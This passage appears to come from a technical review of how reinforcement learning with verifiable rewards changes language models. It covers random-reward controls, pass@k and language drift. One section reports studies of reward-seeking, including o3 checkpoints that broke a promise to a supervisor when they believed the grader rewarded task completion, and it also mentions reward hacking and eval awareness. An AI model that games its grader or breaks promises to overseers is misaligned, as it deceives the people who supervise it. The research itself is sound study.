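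The prompt asked for the answer on a separate line after four hash marks. Of the 15 random-reward runs that finished at 50% or higher, 11 would have scored zero if the checker had required that line. These models had not learned the requested format, and some had stopped using it. They did produce more correct numbers, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that, with or without the format requirement, the scores do not cleanly separate mathematical ability from presentation.

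### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

A stronger model writes better answers, so chance rewards more correct ones. That could be why it gains more, and Chen and colleagues' account relies on a difference of this kind. Mao and colleagues removed the difference by training two checkpoints on exactly the same answers with exactly the same coin tosses. They used the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on each set, 16 times over:

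| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

When both checkpoints trained on the mid-training checkpoint's answers, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both saw the same answers and rewards, so the gap must come from how each model responds to an update, not from the quality of the answers. These runs used no clipping, so large gains under random rewards do not require it.

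The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The gap of 10.7 points has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0, but the mid-training checkpoint gained more in only 11 of the 16 pairs. Of the six tests that Mao and colleagues planned, one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further, up or down, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers.

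A model that starts at 2.5% also has almost no room to get worse, which makes it look unresponsive. Under the second way of reading answers, the pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5% to averages of 28.8% and 21.2% on the two sets of answers, while the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to 38.4% and 39.3%. The two models still responded differently, but now the one that started with the lower score was the one that improved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random rewards favor whichever model is already better at the task.

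### Questions made of random tokens

If the reward contains no information, perhaps the training questions supply some. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before training. They kept the random rewards and the math test the same and changed only the text the model trained on. Except in the last row below, the prompt still contained an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and give a final answer:

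| Training text | Runs | Mean score | Best score | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 |
| Math problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 |
| Questions from non-mathematical subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Random tokens with the math instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 |

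A model can apparently improve a lot at arithmetic after training on gibberish if the gibberish comes with an instruction to do math. Mao and colleagues think the instruction leads the model to produce the kind of text it uses for math problems. Random rewards can then strengthen a useful part of that behavior by chance.

But the average score fell with the instruction and stayed level without it. Real math problems gave the lowest average. The instruction made the score easier to change in both directions. With random tokens, half of the 32 runs that had the instruction ended more than ten points from where they started, and none of the 32 runs without it did. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the difference in successes, four with the instruction and none without, could easily be chance.

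For the random text without the instruction, Mao and colleagues also removed digits and words such as "math" and "answer" from the random tokens. The experiment therefore shows that cues about the task matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

They repeated the comparison on two other base models, with eight runs of each kind. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.3% to an average of 50.8%, but individual runs ended anywhere between 0% and 91.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to an average of 16.6%, although one run reached 64.0%. Without the instruction, the averages were 46.4% for Qwen and 19.6% for Llama. Qwen again gained on average, but the gain could be luck because the eight runs varied so much.

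### Reachability

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards as a measuring tool. An ordinary test shows what a model does now, and they want to measure what further training could get it to do. They call this reachability and define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here θ₀ is the starting model, J is its test score, and 𝒜 is a training method from an allowed set 𝔄. B is the training budget and U stands for the chance events of a run. Reachability is the highest average score that any allowed method can achieve within the budget.

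Researchers have long tried to find out what a model knows by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. But a successful probe may have learned the task from the labels in its training data, in which case it reveals little about the model. Methods for finding out what a model knows therefore must not use correct answers. Random rewards meet this requirement because they don't depend on the correct answers.

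The proof imagines two training runs with the same starting model, questions and random numbers but different answer keys. The two models write the same first answers because nothing has yet distinguished them. The coin tosses are the same too, so the first updates are identical. The second answers must then also be the same, and so on to the end of training. The two final models are identical whichever key is the right one, so no gain can have come from the key. In the language of information theory, the reward R and the correctness C of an answer share no information once the question X and the training history H are known:

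$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0$$

This holds only if no one uses the answer key to choose among the finished runs. Picking the best of eight runs takes at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), which is enough to choose the run that scored 77.5% over the one that scored 2.5%. The best-run scores in the paper's main charts therefore depend on the answer key, even though the training did not. The definition of reachability uses the average over runs, so the averages are the appropriate measure. Mao and colleagues also chose their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs that they scored against correct answers.

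Random rewards are only one method that uses no answers, and leaving the model alone is another, so a low average score under random rewards doesn't mean that reachability is low. The average loss of 11.8 points at one mid-training checkpoint shows only that random rewards were a bad method there.

The proof establishes where the improvement did not come from. For how an update with no average direction can still change a model's average behavior, Mao and colleagues give an approximation:

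$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C(\theta)\big)$$

In this formula, f is a smooth measure of behavior, η is the step size and ĝ is the random update. The matrix C describes which directions the random updates tend to take, and ∇²f describes how f curves around the current model. The trace, tr, combines the two into one number. Random steps raise f on average if f curves upward in those directions, and lower it if f curves downward.

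This formula puts the drift explanation, with its valleys and peaks, into mathematical form. The model determines the curvature, and the prompt affects which answers the model writes and so which directions the updates take. Random tokens alone may push the model in directions that have little to do with arithmetic. The formula cannot be used to predict whether a given model is in a valley or on a peak, and accuracy is not smooth, so Mao and colleagues offer it only as an intuition.

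### Predicting who will gain

A useful theory of the starting model would predict which models gain before they are trained. The starting score is a poor predictor. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2, those with higher starting scores tended to gain less from random rewards, with a correlation of about −0.5. Twelve checkpoints is a small sample, and part of the correlation is automatic because each gain is measured from the starting score. But if stronger models gain more, as Chen and colleagues hold, the correlation should be positive. Of two checkpoints that both started at 19.0%, one gained 3.6 points on average and the other lost 11.8.

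Pass@k remains the better candidate for predicting which models gain, because it can detect ability that does not show in a model's usual answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues used it to sort only two models, and Mao and colleagues leave it to future work. A good test would be to measure pass@k at each OLMo checkpoint, with a checker that ignores invented questions, and see whether it predicts the average gain over many seeds. Averages over eight seeds are still rough. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

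## What the results show about reasoning learned from rewards

Models trained with RLVR often write longer solutions, check their own steps and start again when an approach fails. Researchers disagree about whether these are habits from pretraining that training made more frequent, or new behaviors that the model developed because they earned reward. The random-reward results led some people to suspect that much of RLVR's success comes from making existing habits more frequent.

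This dispute mixes up where a behavior came from and why it spread. A habit can come from pretraining and still spread because it earns reward. Under correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first and later fell, which is what one would expect if the reward favored code only as long as it was the better style. Still, the two views do predict different results:

| Evidence | If training only makes existing habits more frequent | If reward also builds new behavior |
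|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | A habit can spread if something other than the reward pushes it | The new behavior should not appear reliably |
| Pass@k | Accuracy rises with one attempt but not with many | Accuracy also rises with many attempts |
| Tasks the base model cannot do | No gain | A gain, if training gives the model some way to find a solution |

### What a random reward can rule out

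A random-reward run resembles the placebo group in a drug trial. The model trains on the same questions, writes its own answers and goes through the same number of updates, but its reward no longer depends on what it writes. Suppose that training with correct rewards raises the share of answers in which a model checks its work from 10% to 30%. If the share also rises to 30% under random rewards, the rise alone is no evidence that the model learned from correct rewards that checking helps.

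A simple formula makes the reasoning exact. Imagine a learner that can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately. If a share $p$ of its answers has some trait, then over an amount of training $s$ that share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{ds}=p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection. If 10% of answers include checking, and 60% of those are correct compared with 40% of the rest, the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. With random rewards the two averages are equal and the rate is zero. A trait that still grows, on average over many runs, must have some other cause, such as clipping or the way that updates to shared parameters spill over from one answer to another.

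The rate is also zero when $p$ is zero, so this learner can never acquire a behavior it doesn't already show. Real networks are less restricted, because a change that favors one behavior can make a related one possible.

The formula requires only that the trait be correlated with the reward. A phrase that good solutions happen to contain will become more common even if it contributes nothing. So when a behavior grows under correct rewards and not under random ones, the reward probably explains the growth, but the behavior may still be useless. Researchers have to test directly whether it helps, for example by forcing or banning it, as Shao and colleagues did with Python.

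A rise in scores under random rewards does not prove that the same cause raised them in the ordinary run, where the reward may have had an additional effect. The random-reward control also has to match the ordinary run, because its result can depend on the prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two sets of prompts. With 100 math questions, its scores rose, as in the original experiments. With 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, its MATH score barely improved and its AMC score fell.

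An instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model did much worse. After about 400 steps of random rewards on 100 math questions, its GSM8K score dropped from 86% to about 32%, although it became slightly more certain of its answers. Its scores on general knowledge and on following instructions fell by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already tends strongly to give good answers in that subject. But their narrow and broad sets differ in size as well as subject, so repeating the same 100 questions may explain part of the difference.

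Even with matching prompts, a coin toss is an imperfect control. When a model is right 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no wrong answer, and correct rewards for those groups don't change the model. Coin tosses almost always reward some answers in a group and not others, so they keep changing the model. A closer control would shuffle the correct rewards within each group, keeping the number of rewarded answers the same but choosing them at random.

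### Why 21.4 of 29.1 points does not mean three quarters

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, but this does not show that about three quarters of ordinary RLVR is amplification. That would follow only if training with correct rewards had changed the model in all the same ways as training with random rewards, plus others worth 7.7 points. The two runs produced different models, one of which wrote code in almost every answer and the other in fewer than half.

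The totals do not establish that random and correct rewards improved the model's answers to the same questions. The untrained model got 253 of the 500 questions wrong. Random rewards added 107 correct answers and correct rewards added about 145, for a sum of about 252, so the two runs could in principle have fixed entirely different questions. That is very unlikely, and Yan and colleagues found a good deal of overlap on a newer test.

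The fraction also depends on when the run stops, how well the researchers measured the starting score, and which model they chose:

| Comparison on MATH-500 | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step 150 | 15.6 | 28.8 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step 300 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| The same, from the higher starting score of 64.3% | 6.5 | 14.2 | 46% |
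| OLMo2-7B | at most 0.4 | 15.5 | under 3% |

It is also unclear whether the gain from random rewards is amplification. Some of it could come from recalled answers, or from the effects of drift on a model whose usual prompt suits it badly. The additional 7.7 points from correct rewards may not be new reasoning either, because correct rewards also strengthen existing habits and are better at favoring the useful ones. Amplification's share of the gain in ordinary RLVR could therefore be higher than three quarters, or much lower.

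### Old habits and many attempts

The best evidence for amplification comes from experiments in which researchers knew or controlled what the model could do before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on chosen mixtures of math text and then applied reinforcement learning. The models converged on one of the answer formats in the mixture, and which one depended partly on model size.

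*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B when both received the same reward training on the Countdown number puzzle. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before training, while Llama did not. Llama caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of these habits, and examples with wrong solutions worked about as well as examples with right ones. Training with rewards could evidently build on checking and backtracking, but it did not produce them in Llama within the training the researchers gave it.

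Yue and colleagues (2025) made the broadest case, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models' pass@k scores before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't extend the range of problems they can solve.

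A base model can overtake its trained version when both get many attempts, because training concentrates probability on fewer answers. For example, a base model might solve one problem in half of its attempts and another in 5%. If the trained model always solves the first and never the second, pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 50%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model's average success rate is 98%, while the trained model's is still 50%.

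Pass@k can overrate a base model, because with enough attempts some right answers will be guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 tries. Models guess better than that. Checking the solutions as well as the answers would remove some of this doubt.

Guessing matters less on easier questions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. Its average success rate on them was already 23.5% in a single attempt and 60% in four, so it could already solve them fairly often. One would expect training to make a model more reliable on such problems.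 Little can be inferred from this result about problems the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

### Behavior the base model almost never shows

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. A reward for the final answer is sparse, so the model has nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. To test how much the starting probability of success matters, they trained several models to produce one exact line, a misquotation of *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. A model received a reward only if its text contained the whole line.

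| Model | Chance of producing the line before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-1.7B then received partial credit based on how many letters it would have to change to reach the target. This dense reward brought its success rate to nearly 50%.

For mathematics, Clay and colleagues used a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this right in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with a reward for the final answer raised that to only 10.2%. They then had another language model award credit for each of five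 steps in the known solution, with larger rewards for later steps, and the success rate rose to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the pass@k argument, but the untrained model was already right five times in 128. At that rate, it would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. So, judged by answers alone, the experiment does not show that training enabled the model to solve a problem its base could not. They also report that some of the trained model's solutions combined partial steps in ways that differed from the reference solution, and complete valid solutions may have been rarer before training than correct answers.

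They also trained versions of each model to avoid the target, which brought its probability close to zero. These versions never reached the target, even with dense rewards. On the AIME problem, the average reward still rose to about 0.6, so the model was relearning the intermediate steps. The experiments are good evidence that better rewards help a model find rare behavior, but they don't show that reward alone can produce behavior that is absent. The dense reward was also a kind of teaching, since whoever writes it must already know the steps of the solution.

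The starting probability of a behavior doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns it. Qwen2-7B learned the movie line from a starting chance of 3.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a 3.9% chance on the AIME problem and did not learn it from the final answer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes a more specific measure. In its controlled tasks, a model learned a new action once that action had won in enough groups of attempts. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and it held across learning rates, variants of GRPO and model sizes.

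Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the base model has to be measured before anyone can say whether reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities or teaches new ones. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it can do the steps but never combines them, the obstacle is composition. If it can't do the steps, it has to learn them some other way. Qu tested the scheme on artificial tasks with three small models. The scheme would put the AIME problem close to the border between amplification and composition, which may be why partial credit helped so much there.

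### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

If training only made existing habits more frequent, a model's reasoning should go on looking like text from its pretraining. In some models it doesn't. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how reasoning text moves away from ordinary human language. They define the drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

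Here $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same kind of measure as the penalty in GRPO. Sullivan and Koller prove that this drift can grow without limit when a model is rewarded for its final answer, because the reward doesn't depend on the text that leads up to it. Fine-tuning on worked solutions limits the drift, because the model imitates a fixed body of text.

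A proof that drift can happen does not say when it will. Sullivan and Koller expected it on tasks that are new to the model, and trained three small base models on GSM8K to find out, with five runs of RLVR and five of fine-tuning for each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each solution off at ten different points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. In the last column, a negative number means that the RLVR solutions were harder to follow:

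| Model | First answer right before training | Last answer right before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility, RLVR minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Qwen often gave the right answer and then invented another question. According to Sullivan and Koller, learning to stop after the answer accounts for about two thirds of its gain. Llama and Gemma had to improve in some other way, and their reasoning became harder to read, while Qwen's did not. This difference remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

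This is evidence that RLVR can do more than bring out a finished skill, but the task may not have been entirely new to Llama. Llama's two starting scores count different questions, so together they show that it answered about 8% correctly before training. If it had an 8% chance of answering each question correctly, 16 attempts per question would solve 74% of them, and training could have raised its score from 8% to 23% by amplifying a skill it already had. Measuring pass@k before training would show whether this happened. With three models and one dataset, the contrast could also come from something else about Qwen.

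The odd language also probably did not spread because it earned reward. Llama and Gemma models from different runs were worse at reading one another's solutions than their fine-tuned counterparts were, so the language had changed differently in each run. If reward had favored a particular useful language, the runs would more likely have developed similar language. The drift looks more like a side effect in a part of the answer that the reward does not constrain. Training the same models with random rewards would help test this. If their reasoning became just as hard to read, the search for better solutions could not be the cause.

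### Models that side with their grader

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns about the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores its answers. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, even though it has no concept of reward. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch tampering.

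As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like an honest one. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature of computer code, such as double quotes, and that another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They measured the difference as

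$$\Delta_f=\mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive number means the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority in most tests. It had trouble with the version that was supposed to please users.

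They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or an imaginary European law. The checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that the later ones had simply become more responsive to invented documents in general.

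The same trend appeared when honesty was at stake. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's result before it was given any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In those runs, it still did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

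This study comes closest of those here to showing that a behavior spread because it earned reward. But it has no random-reward run for comparison, and it doesn't show that the behavior was new, since a model can learn about graders from its pretraining text. Reward-seeking may be another tendency the model already had, which reward made common.

The result may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This does not refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently, but it does count against the idea that any RLVR run will make a model side with its grader. Højmark and colleagues' results also vary a lot between models. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that others had trained to hack their rewards both followed the grader more than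 the originals did, but the average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### The pressures that make a trait spread

Writing code, drifting language and siding with a grader could each become more common for a different reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that change how common a trait is. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly verbal arguments, and to direct countermeasures at the pressure that causes an unwanted trait.

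The random-reward experiments show why that is useful. They suggest at least four pressures, each of which would leave different traces:

| Why the trait spreads | What one would see |
|---|---|
| It helps the model earn reward | It grows under correct rewards, and banning it lowers the score |
| It accompanies something else that earns reward | It grows under correct rewards, but banning it costs little |
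| The algorithm favors whatever is already common | It grows under random rewards with clipping and not without |
| The parameters drift | It grows in some runs and shrinks in others |

Several pressures probably affected code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B at once. Code use grew under random rewards when clipping was on, and banning it stopped the gain in math scores under one reward but not under another.

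*Physics of RL*, a separate piece of work, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a run has 1,000 groups of answers. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick for that task can earn reward in every group. If they are split evenly among ten kinds, the trick can earn reward in only 100 groups, while working out what the grader checks for may earn it in all 1,000. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still become dominant if training is varied enough. The experiments with random rewards used math questions almost exclusively, so they would be poorly suited to detecting reward-seeking.

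### From a few hundred steps to frontier training

Most of these results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, trained for a few hundred steps. Developers train their leading models for much longer and on many kinds of tasks. Longer training matters most for behavior that is rare at first. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs produced about 307,000 answers, so a solution that turns up once in a million attempts had only a 26% chance of appearing. In a run 100 times as long, it would appear about 31 times on average, and the model would have some chance of learning it. Whether a base model can learn to do something therefore depends partly on how long it is trained.

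A few studies have found different results with longer training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a run that seemed to have leveled off at 30.0% accuracy. When the researchers continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, it reached 40.8%. They conclude that short training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer training can add modest real improvements. According to Sullivan and Koller, Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, also found new behavior on tasks unfamiliar to the model.

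Other traits also keep changing as RLVR continues. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was trained on the same data as OLMo-3-32B-Think, but with about three more weeks of RLVR. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the longer training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that someone might be testing it. Such remarks were almost absent during pretraining. Instruction tuning made them common, a later round of tuning on preferred answers nearly removed them, and RLVR brought them back. This trait came from an earlier stage of training, but it would have been easy to miss in a run of 300 steps.

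The leading models have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the solutions can't have been in the pretraining data. The models must at least have combined known steps in new ways. These solutions don't show how much of the ability came from reward, because pretraining on more and better text also improves models, and a base model might have found some of the same proofs with enough attempts.

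The percentages from Qwen2.5-Math-7B should therefore not be applied to frontier models in either direction. Random rewards would still be a valid control, because they contain no information about correctness at any scale. Repeating a whole frontier run with them would be far too expensive, but a developer could copy the model at several points in its training and continue each copy for a few hundred steps, once with the true rewards and once with the same rewards shuffled within each group. If reward-seeking or self-checking grew only with the true rewards, across several repetitions, that would be good evidence that the reward was responsible.
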